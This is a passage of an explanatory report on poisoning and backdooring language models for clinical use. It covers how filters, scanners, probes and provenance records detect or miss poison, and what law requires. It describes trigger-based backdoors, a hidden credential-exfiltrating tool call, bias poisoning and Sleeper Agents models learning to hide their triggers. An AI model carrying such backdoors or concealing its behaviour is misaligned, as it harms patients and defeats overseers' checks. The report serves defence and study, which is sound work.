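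Comparing identical mistakes can help investigators find their source. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how James Heathers, a research fraud investigator, found the same few strange phrases in about 200 papers. He concluded that they had a common source, probably a business that sells fake papers. Hospitals would need to pool their reports of wrong answers to find a similar pattern.

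### Unchecked answers become source material

People also save what a model writes, and other people and models later read it. One possible example is invented references in biomedical papers. Researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive, and found 4,046 that appeared to be invented, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The researchers suspect language models but don't rule out other causes, such as businesses that produce fake papers.

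Only about one reference in 24,000 was invented, so the archive as a whole is still sound. But Rock-Torcivia reports that the affected papers included 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews. Guideline writers rely on both. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI tool had added a fake reference to one of his own papers. The reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

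Alber and colleagues had classed PubMed as a source that outsiders could not easily corrupt. The invented references got into its archive without an attack, because authors, reviewers and editors did not check them. This does not show that any later model has learned something false from them. They are scattered over many subjects, so they are unlikely to teach a model any one false claim. A poisoned model could do more damage, because it would repeat the same claim to thousands of users. If enough of those users published the claim, their documents would resemble the poisoned training data in the laboratory experiments.

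Legal databases have a similar problem, because a reader or a model that finds the name of a fake case there needs some sign that the case does not exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how these databases represent invented authorities.

In a hospital, an error could return much sooner, without anyone training a new model. Schwartz and colleagues warn that users can easily copy a model's mistakes into a patient's record. If an assistant's false statement about kidney function goes into the notes on Monday, the assistant may retrieve it on Tuesday as part of the patient's history. Replacing the model would not correct the notes, so the new model would process the same false statement.

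## Can poisoned data or a tampered model be detected before use?

Suppose an attacker gets 5,000 poisoned documents into a collection of a billion, and the provider's filter catches 90% of them. The 500 that get through are twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make their models produce gibberish. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, the provider throws away about ten million of them to remove 4,500 poisoned ones.

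An attacker can make up for a filter by planting more. If the filter catches a share r of the poison and the attacker needs n documents in the training set, the attacker must plant:

n ÷ (1 − r)

If a filter catches 90% of poisoned data, an attacker must submit ten times as much to get the same amount through. If it catches 99%, the attacker must submit 100 times as much. Graf and colleagues estimated that getting 250 poisoned comments through would take about 190,000 attempts. A further filter that caught 90% of the remaining poison would raise that to 1.9 million, which would stop a person typing comments by hand but perhaps not a program.

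Losing ten million good documents does the provider little harm, because ordinary quality filters reject far more than 1% of a collection. False alarms are the bigger problem, as they are with filters for retrieved documents. Only about one flagged document in 2,200 would be poisoned, so a provider could remove most of the poisoned documents without learning that anyone had attacked it.

### What filters and judges miss

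An anomaly filter flags examples that look unlike the rest of the data, so it struggles when the poison looks ordinary. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a provider that collects fine-tuning examples from the public. Poisoned examples made up about 2% of the data and caused the finished model to reveal other contributors' questions. The best filter scored 0.378 on F1, a measure that combines P, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with R, the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags:

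F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A score of 0.378 means that the filter caught at least 23% of the poisoned examples, which is the share it would have caught if every example it flagged had been poisoned. The paper reports that the filter missed most of the poisoned examples, so it caught between 23% and 50% of them.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect poisoning by a sign that an attacker cannot hide. A small set of poisoned examples has to push the model repeatedly in one direction, so the examples usually share a phrase or an association. The filter compares each example with its neighbours and counts recurring phrases. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. At those rates, it would reduce the 5,000 poisoned documents to 80, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor, but it would also remove 54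 million clean documents.

Those results come from pictures paired with text and may not hold for text alone. Some attackers who knew how the filter worked got past it, and it also removed data from collections that contained no poison. Rare but legitimate examples can also look extreme, so a filter like this might discard the few good pages about a rare disease.

A provider can also ask a language model to judge each example. This works well when the poison is visibly strange or harmful. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. The paper also tested fine-tuning data that taught models to favour a chosen person, country or religion, even though each example looked innocuous. In the main comparison, neither the judges nor the word-frequency filters flagged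 more than 6% of this poison, roughly the rate at which they flag clean data. Telling a judge exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted barely helped.

The attack survived all 11 defences the researchers applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every answer. In three of four cases, paraphrasing more than halved how often GPT-4.1 mini named the attacker's favourite, so the researchers understate its effect when they call it marginal. In the fourth case, the rate rose. Each figure is based on only 50 questions.

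The experiment also favoured the attacker, because every example in the dataset was poisoned by default. Unlike Souly and colleagues' backdoors, this effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, so an outsider who added a few hundred examples to a large dataset would probably achieve little. The attack is more dangerous to a company that downloads a complete fine-tuning dataset from somebody it doesn't know.

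### Rewriting the data

A developer can have a language model rewrite all the data instead of trying to find the poison. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed nearly all the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about brands. By the formula above, rewriting would multiply the attacker's work by about 83 for gibberish but only 1.5 for a false claim.

Their backdoor for unlocking harmful answers fell between the two, because the trigger rarely survived but the harmful answers did in 70.0% of documents. Rewriting had mostly turned a hidden backdoor into openly harmful training text. That text might weaken the model's safety training for every user, but ordinary tests would be more likely to reveal the problem.

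In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) guided the rewriting model by showing it, for each fine-tuning example, similar examples retrieved from a collection believed to be safe. They tested this "open-book" method against five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They measured attack success as the share of triggered prompts that drew a harmful answer.

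| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% |
| Open-book rewriting | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without safe examples | Before training | 40.2% |
| CROW, a modified training method | During training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes | After training | 49.0% |
| Two simpler adjustments to the finished model | After training | 67.1% and 71.5% |

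Open-book rewriting did best, but nearly a third of the attacks still worked. It added little time at this scale, raising the total for one attack test from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, and it did not lower the models' average scores on standard benchmarks. It also reduced the damage from harmful examples without a trigger. When these made up 2% of the data, the models obeyed 57% to 76% of harmful requests without open-book rewriting and 26% to 35% with it.

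All these attacks were meant to make the models obey harmful requests, and none planted a plausible false fact. There is no obvious reason why a rewriting model that screens for harmful content would change a calmly written sentence giving the wrong dose, unless one of the safe examples happens to contain the right dose. Rewriting a pretraining collection would also cost far more than rewriting a small fine-tuning dataset.

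| Method | What the defender needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly filter | A picture of normal data | Poison that looks ordinary |
| Search for shared patterns | The whole collection, for comparison | Attacks designed around the filter |
| Language-model judge | An idea of what harmful text looks like | Examples that are harmless one at a time |
| Rewriting | A trusted rewriting model, and ideally safe examples | False claims in fluent prose |

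Graf and colleagues suggest a simpler defence against poisoned comments: removing reader comments from web pages before training. A developer would not have to identify the poisoned comments, but would lose the useful ones too. Graf and colleagues did not test this defence.

### Questioning the finished model

Some poisoned data will get through, so a provider also needs to check the trained model. The obvious check is to ask the model questions, which Draganov and colleagues did with models they had poisoned to favour something. When the evaluations used direct questions, a second model acting as judge flagged the poisoned models 100% of the time, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. An automated auditor that holds longer conversations hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questions worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

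A test can also fail because it covers the wrong output. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent whose visible reply is the same with or without the trigger. With the trigger, the agent also makes a tool call that sends out login credentials. A hospital that reads only the agent's answers would miss this, so it also needs a record of every action the agent takes.

Poisoning sometimes leaves traces that a tester can find without the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some had become easy to talk out of their safety rules in general, and some had unusual scores on a test of truthfulness. But most of these models were fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned. The poisoned agents in the pretraining experiment, whose training data contained far less poison, scored the same as clean ones.

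### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues also tested ways to find the trigger itself. They assumed a defender who had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data or clean model for comparison. Three methods that gradually adjust a string of text until the model misbehaves never found the real trigger. They found other strings that made the model break its safety rules, which they might also find in a clean model.

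A cruder method succeeded wherever the backdoor worked well. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. They could identify the true trigger because it caused the planted behaviour most often. A real defender would not know the trigger and would have to build a list that included it. That is feasible if the trigger is a single token, but a two-token trigger could be any of 576 million ordered pairs drawn from 24,000 tokens. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes backdoors that need two phrases at once, one in the system's standing instructions and one in the user's question, which would make the search even harder.

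Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger by extracting candidates from the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that poisoned it and often repeats pieces of them when prompted with the markers that normally structure a chat. The scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious fragments and tests each one. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

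Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. If those models were typical, a clean scan would cut the odds of a backdoor to about an eighth of their previous level (5 ÷ 41). The false-alarm result is less certain, because a scanner that flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of 13 (0.9¹³).

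The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked this on their own backdoored model and found that only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

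Poisoning that uses no trigger string is a more serious gap in detection. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes 18 models that behave badly whenever they receive a certain kind of task. A published trigger scanner flagged none of them, although it had found the trigger in a conventional backdoored model. The scanner extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18, but it was designed to detect triggers, and these models had none. Its median score was slightly higher for clean models than for poisoned ones. Such a scanner would probably also miss a false claim about a drug planted through poisoned training data or edited weights.

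### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that scores a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads a prompt. It usually multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. Anthropic's researchers built probes for their *Sleeper Agents* models without using the trigger or examples of the harmful behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger had a better than 99% chance of scoring higher than one without it.

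This kind of probe is more useful as an alarm while the model is running than as a test before purchase, because it responds only when the trigger is present. Halloran and Bhatt also cite later work in which such detection proved brittle and depended heavily on how much of the data was poisoned.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method is meant for use before deployment. They take a public model that they believe is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation never learns the backdoor. They then give both models a larger set of prompts and score each prompt x by how far apart the two models are, added up over every layer l:

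s(x) = Σ ‖reference activations at l − suspect activations at l‖

A high score is evidence that the suspect model is doing something the imitation never learned. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also score highly, so an investigator can get a clue without guessing the exact trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models, then measured how well the top ten groups matched the real trigger on a scale from 0 to 1. The method's rankings scored between 0.30 and 0.80, while a random order scored about 0.01 to 0.02.

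The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so prompts further from the triggers might give weaker clues. The method also only ranks prompts, and even a clean model has some that score highest, so a person has to decide whether the top scores indicate a problem.

### What a customer can check over a connection

| Check | Access needed | Model sizes in tests | Main limit |
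|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | The model's answers | Up to commercial models such as GPT-4.1 | Seldom finds a behaviour that needs a trigger |
| Trying a list of triggers | The model's answers | 1 to 70 billion parameters | The trigger has to be on the list |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | 270 million to 14 billion | Weak on variable outputs and missing triggers |
| Comparing activations | The weights and a clean public model | Mostly 7 billion | Needs prompts close to the trigger |

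A hospital that uses a provider's model over the internet can run only the first two checks, because the others need activations or attention patterns that exist only on the provider's machines. Microsoft says its scanner does not work on proprietary models that can be used only this way.

Even trying a list of triggers, using the search that Hughes and colleagues ran, would take about 3.6 million questions for each behaviour of concern (24,000 × 150), and the hospital would normally pay for every one. The provider might also block the questions because they would resemble an attack, or update the model before the search finished.

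A hospital that runs open weights can use all four checks if it has the staff, and can also compare the file with a trusted original. A provider can also compare the model with earlier versions, but this helps only if those versions predate the poison. *BackFlush* (2026) points out that a method that looks for sudden changes in the weights during training can mistake poison present from the start for normal behaviour.

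### What to do with a poisoned model

Blocking a known trigger in incoming text is unlikely to be enough to stop a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors it studied, which fits Microsoft's finding about partial triggers.

The pretraining experiments showed that further training on clean data weakens some backdoors and leaves others intact. The *Sleeper Agents* experiment, cited by Haselhorst and colleagues, found that training a model to behave well when it sees suspected triggers can teach it to hide its real trigger. Latent adversarial training does not require engineers to guess the trigger. They disturb the model's activations in ways that provoke bad behaviour, then train it to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent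 Systems* reports that this removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training in the models tested.

Engineers can also try to disable only the part of the model that carries the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into separate features, and found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching off some features suppressed the planted behaviour. But the features that recognised the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the response, so an engineer who disabled only the feature that best identified the trigger could leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, whereas a hospital checking a model would not.

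Another option is to suppress the behaviour while the model generates its answer, but this is slow. CleanGen, which works this way, reduced attack success to 14.7% in one of Halloran and Bhatt's models but left it near 60% in the other three. In their timing test, it increased generation time from 0.3 minutes to 29.3.

Retraining without the poisoned data is the surest remedy, since the clean models in the agent experiment never produced the planted command. But the provider has to know which data to leave out. If it can trace the poison to one source but cannot identify the bad examples, as in *Phantom Transfer*, it must drop the whole source. Retraining a leading commercial model would also be extremely expensive, and customers would need a substitute in the meantime. The previous version would be safe only if its training data did not contain the same poison.

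## What can a buyer verify about a model's origin, and what does the law require?

A hospital that cannot find a backdoor by testing can still ask where its model came from. The answer is most useful when the hospital can check it against provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and what anyone has done to it since. Several kinds of provenance record exist, and each proves less than a buyer might assume.

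### How a signature on a model file works

A digital signature depends on two linked keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and lets everyone have the public one. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models, which works roughly like this:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights and settings.
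2. The publisher puts the hashes in a list, M, and uses the private key to compute a signature, s = Sign(private key, M).
3. The hospital downloads everything and computes the hashes again. If one differs from the list, that file has changed.
4. The hospital's software runs Verify(public key, M, s), which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that list.

The fourth step depends on having the right public key. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT with its own key, and anyone who checked the signature against that key would have found it valid. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance whose signature it expects. IBM signs its open Granite models through Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to online identities, and its user guide, *Signature verification*, has users check for one particular IBM address. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and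 transparency with Sigstore*, the service can also record each signing in a public log. A publisher that watches the log could spot a signature somebody else had made in its name.

Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led work on the format, with contributors from Meta, Microsoft and others. These companies may not all sign their models, and IBM still calls its own signing experimental.

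A signature does not show whether the training data was clean. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned text and signs the result, every check still succeeds, because the hospital has received exactly the model the developer released. Maruseac and colleagues leave details such as training data sources to future versions of the format.

### Hashes for datasets

In 2025 the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of its main recommendations is to use dataset hashes, which let a developer discard any item that has changed since the curator published it. The agencies also want anyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes could use those signatures to trace a bad example to one staff account.

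A matching hash shows only that the data has not changed since the curator computed the hash. If a Wikipedia snapshot captures a malicious edit, its hash will still match. Text crawled from the open web is even harder to verify because, as the agencies point out, there is no curated original to compare it with.

For crawled data, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. This would make a single planted page less useful to an attacker. But a group like the Pravda network controls many sites, which a simple count would treat as independent sources. The rule could also discard correct information about a rare disease that only one specialist site has published.

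### A list of ingredients

An AI bill of materials lists the data, models and software in a system. The vendor records each component's name, supplier, version and, where possible, hash, then signs the list. The hospital's software can compare the list with databases of known weaknesses. When attackers altered LiteLLM, a hospital with complete lists could have searched them for the package instead of calling every vendor.

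In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for these lists, with 50 entries in seven groups. A hospital would learn which model the vendor started from, who fine-tuned it, where the datasets came from, and whether the system exchanges data with outside services such as web search. The working group considered an entry for how much the system can do without human approval but left it out.

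The entries can be much less informative than they sound. A vendor that builds on a hosted model has no weights file to hash, so the working group tells it to write "unknown". The group's examples of how to describe the way a dataset was collected include "web crawling". The signature on the list identifies the author and protects the list from later changes, but the author may still be wrong or dishonest. The working group says a list is not sufficient without other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

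These lists are voluntary, and AI versions are new. CISA was already arguing in 2023 that software lists should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). Lists for ordinary software are better established. The US government set minimum contents for them in 2021, and CISA and its partners replaced those in July 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

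### A record made during training

Attested training would tie a model to its data without relying on the developer's word. It needs secure hardware, a processor with an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot tamper with and a private key that the manufacturer has built in. The developer loads the training program and the data. The processor hashes both, runs the training, hashes the finished weights and signs the results together. In simplified form:

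record = Sign(processor's key, [hash(program), hash(data), hash(weights)])

The buyer uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature, then compares the last hash with the model file.

Mithril Security proposed a system of this kind, called AICert, in 2023, according to TechHQ's *Can zero-trust LLMs overcome poisoned generative AI?*. Such a record would have exposed an edit like PoisonGPT's, because the edited weights would no longer match the hash the processor signed. It would not reveal poisoned documents in the original data, but if investigators later found poison in a dataset, they could use the records to identify every attested model trained on it.

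A hash is of little use to a hospital unless someone the hospital trusts can examine the data behind it, and most commercial providers keep that data private. Leading models also train on thousands of processors at once, so many separate records would have to be consistent with one another.

Attested training appears to be far less established than signing. Sharif writes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, that no production system links individual answers to a model version and its training data. The proposal would create that link, but it has not been adopted as a standard.

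### What two hospitals can check

One hospital might send its questions to a provider's service while another runs downloaded weights.

| Question | Hospital using a provider's service | Hospital running downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the weights the developer released? | It has no file to check, so it takes the provider's word | It can verify a signature or hash, if the developer publishes one |
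| Has the model changed since the hospital tested it? | It can repeat its tests and look for different answers | It can compute the hash of its own files again |
| What software does the product use? | It can ask the vendor for a list, but cannot inspect the provider's servers | It can list and scan what is on its own machines |
| What text trained the model? | It takes the provider's word | It takes the developer's word, unless the developer has released the data |
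| Has anyone looked for a backdoor? | It can ask for the provider's test results | It can run its own scan of the weights, though the scan may miss a backdoor |

The first hospital's repeated tests can detect an update quite well. If an update changes the answers to 2% of dosing questions, a hospital that asks the same 200 questions every week has a 98% chance of seeing at least one change (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). It would first have to measure how much the answers vary without an update, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The tests would not protect against a new backdoor, which would leave all 200 answers unchanged.

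Goh and colleagues propose that vendors document where their training data came from, which they compare to drug manufacturers disclosing the origin of their ingredients. Before deployment, hospital IT staff would verify this documentation and check the model's origin and backdoor tests, while a clinical committee would oversee the medical evaluation. Unlike a laboratory testing a tablet for contamination, however, hospital IT staff can often do little more than confirm that a vendor's documents exist and agree with one another.

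### What a contract can add

A contract can give the hospital earlier warning of problems and make somebody responsible for them, but it cannot prove where a model came from.

Advance notice of model changes gives the hospital time to repeat its tests before physicians see the new version. The notice should cover changes to the retrieval sources and standing instructions as well as the weights, because any of them can change a dose. A right to a fixed version lets the hospital keep using the tested model for an agreed period. A fixed version also keeps its faults, so the hospital needs an exception for urgent security fixes, similar to the one PyPI recommends for software packages.

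A contract clause on reporting data breaches may apply only when personal information is exposed, and a model can be poisoned without exposing any. The hospital could instead require a report whenever the provider finds an unauthorised change to training data, weights, software or retrieved documents. The clause should also cover the vendor's own suppliers, since the attackers reached LiteLLM through another company's security scanner.

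Audit rights let the hospital, or an outside expert acting for it, examine things customers normally cannot see, such as data records, access logs and tests of the provider's filters. An auditor could check whether the provider knows where its training text came from and who could alter it, but could not read a trillion words of that text. A single hospital has little power to demand audit rights from a leading provider. Several hospitals could share the cost of one audit, or accept a report that the provider commissions for all its customers.

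The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks' contracts for technology that supports critical functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must also help when an incident affects its service. These rules cover technology suppliers in general and do not require any test for poisoned training data.

The hospital that downloaded the weights may have no contract with the developer. Open licences commonly offer the model "as is", with no warranty. The hospital can still negotiate with a company that installs or customises the model, but that company may know no more about the original training data than the hospital does.

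### What official guidance asks for

The NSA and its partners advise buyers to consider requiring providers to certify formally that their systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a provider that never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. More usefully, the agencies say providers should ideally describe their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. A hospital could ask what share of deliberately planted documents the filter caught and how many clean ones it removed.

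Some of the agencies' technical advice looks less reliable than it did in May 2025. They recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues later found that more clean data hardly changed the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor, although dilution may still help against a general loss of quality. The agencies also say that a sudden change in a system's performance is more likely to indicate an attack than a gradual one, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change until its trigger appears. The agencies acknowledge that filtering web-scale data is a best-effort task and that prescribing exact methods is not yet practical.

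The US standards institute, NIST, has published two relevant documents. Vassilev and colleagues' reference work classifies attacks and defences. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) explain what organisations should do about such attacks. They advise buyers to give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware, and to examine a supplier's data and training methods before signing a contract. They also suggest that buyers of AI security tools require vendors to disclose the scope of their models and data and to provide support during incidents. A hospital could reasonably ask the same of a clinical assistant's vendor.

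This profile is a preliminary draft from December 2025, and NIST was still reviewing comments on it in late 2026, according to the project page, *Cyber SI Profile*. The page has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". A private hospital doesn't have to follow any of this guidance unless a law or contract requires it. A buyer can copy the profile's recommendations into a contract without waiting for the final version.

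### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and on pretrained components, which it calls model poisoning. The general requirement to resist outside interference is broad enough to cover a falsified guideline that an assistant retrieves.

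The article sets no maximum attack success rate and does not require signatures, bills of materials or backdoor scans. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves room for argument about what a provider should have done. A provider could take reasonable measures, comply, and still sell a poisoned model, given how much the best available filters and scanners miss.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Awareness may not be enough, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistan trial.

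The Act divides these duties between the companies that supply a system and the organisations that use it:

| Who | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider of the finished system | Make it resistant to poisoning and other attacks, and design it for human oversight |
| Supplier of a model or component | Agree in writing to give the provider the information and help it needs to comply |
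| Deployer, such as a hospital | Follow the instructions, assign trained people with authority to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents |

A hospital that builds a high-risk dosing assistant from downloaded weights and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider, even if it doesn't sell the assistant. It then has a provider's duties, including the duty to address poisoning in a model it did not train. Running its own model gives the hospital more to check and may give it more legal responsibility.

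None of the high-risk duties in the table applies yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

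Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use. As adopted in 2024, the Act's list of stand-alone uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for public benefits, triaging emergency patients and helping judges research the law. The list does not include a private law firm's research assistant. The Act also covers AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, so a dosing assistant in such a device would probably fall under the 2028 date. A general chatbot that a physician consults informally might fall under neither category.

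Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also tell companies that build on their models what type of data they used, where it came from and how they curated it. The hospital's vendor is entitled to that information, but a hospital that only uses the finished product would need a contract term to get it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the second duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A hospital that downloads a smaller open model may therefore have no legal right to details of the training data beyond the public summary, even if it can check every file.

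## How can an answer be checked before anyone acts on it, and what does zero trust add?

The physician can't tell from even a complete record of a model's origin whether the dose on the screen is right, so someone or something has to check the answer itself. Alber and colleagues, who ran the vaccine experiment, also built a program that compares medical answers with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of terms and the relationship between them.

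### One dose through the checker

Suppose the hospital's assistant writes: "This blood thinner treats clots. Kidney failure does not require a lower dose." The first sentence is true, and the second is false and dangerous. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes how the checker would handle them:

1. GPT-4 extracts each claim as a triplet: a term, a relationship and another term. The first sentence becomes (blood thinner, treats, clots).
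2. A second program converts the terms into embeddings and finds the closest terms in the graph, so that "clots" can match "thrombosis". An exact match takes priority over a loose one.
3. The checker looks for that relationship between the two terms. Its graph, called BIOS, holds 416,302 triplets about 21,706 concepts, which software compiled from PubMed.
4. If the graph has no such relationship, the checker flags the claim as potentially harmful.

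The first sentence should pass. The second, the false one about kidney failure, is harder to check because the graph contains almost no negative statements. The checker therefore looks up the positive version of a negative claim and reverses the result. In the researchers' example, "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" correctly passes because no triplet lists aspirin as a treatment for that condition. By the same rule, the kidney failure sentence would also pass unless the graph had a triplet stating that kidney failure requires a lower dose. The relationships named in the supplement include treating, causing, interacting and being contraindicated, but none concerns the size of a dose.

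Stating the dose as a number would not help the checker catch a wrong dose. If GPT-4 extracts only the link between the drug and the disease, a tenfold overdose passes the check. If it also extracts the number, the graph has no dose to compare it with, so the checker flags correct and incorrect doses alike.

Other advice also falls outside the graph. A triplet connects two terms, so it can't easily express that a drug suits most people but not those with a certain kidney result who also take a certain second drug. A graph compiled last year won't include a treatment shown to be effective last month, so the checker would flag correct advice to use it. The checker also examines only what the answer contains, so it can't detect a missing allergy warning.

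### What a recall of 91.9% is worth

In the researchers' test, the checker caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7%. In their review, Artsi and colleagues give the precision as 81.3%, but that would make F1 86.3%. In the supplement, 81.3% is the recall for single claims, so they probably copied the wrong figure.

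The test contained a far higher proportion of harmful text than a hospital would see. The supplement also reports that the checker classified 78.1% of passages correctly. Combined with its other reported scores, this implies that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the checker flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. A program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 score of 83%, almost as high as the checker's.

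If p is the share of passages that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless passages that the checker flags), then:

precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to 100,000 passages, of which one in a thousand is harmful. The test implies the first false-alarm rate, and the other two assume a much better checker.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful passages flagged, out of 100 | Harmless passages flagged | Precision |
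|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 92 | about 56,000 | 0.16% |
| 5% | 92 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 92 | about 1,000 | 8.4% |

If one claim in a thousand is harmful, the same calculation for single claims also gives a precision below 0.2%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the flags to be genuine.

The checker looks up triplets accurately. In a test of 100,000 triplets taken directly from the graph or scrambled to make them false, precision was 100% and recall 98.8%. Its errors must therefore come mostly from converting ordinary sentences into triplets and from true facts that the graph lacks. With a second graph, which the researchers found contained only about 11% of the true relationships, the checker flagged roughly 92% of harmless passages. Its F1 was still 81.8%, so F1 is a poor measure of false alarms.

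The checker has one important advantage because poison in the assistant's weights cannot alter the graph. But the checker and the assistant can still fail together. The extraction step relies on another language model, which may have its own faults. Software also compiled the graph from published papers, so a false paper could enter both the graph and the assistant's training data. Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether an attacker could corrupt such graphs with machine-written text in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*.

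### Tracing a claim to its source

A reviewer can instead look for the evidence behind each claim. The reviewer has to confirm that the source exists, supports the claim, is still current and covers patients like this one. Software can easily check that the source exists, but someone has to read it closely to check the rest. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians often abandoned a correct answer when they thought a cited passage supported the assistant's wrong one.

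As with any cited answer, the reviewer needs the publisher's copy of the source because the hospital's copy could be false. Yang, Zheng and colleagues point out that this can happen by accident as well as through an attack. The reviewer should also trace a guideline's claim back to the original trial or the drug's official labelling. A fraudulent trial could still mislead both the reviewer and the model.

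### Asking a second model

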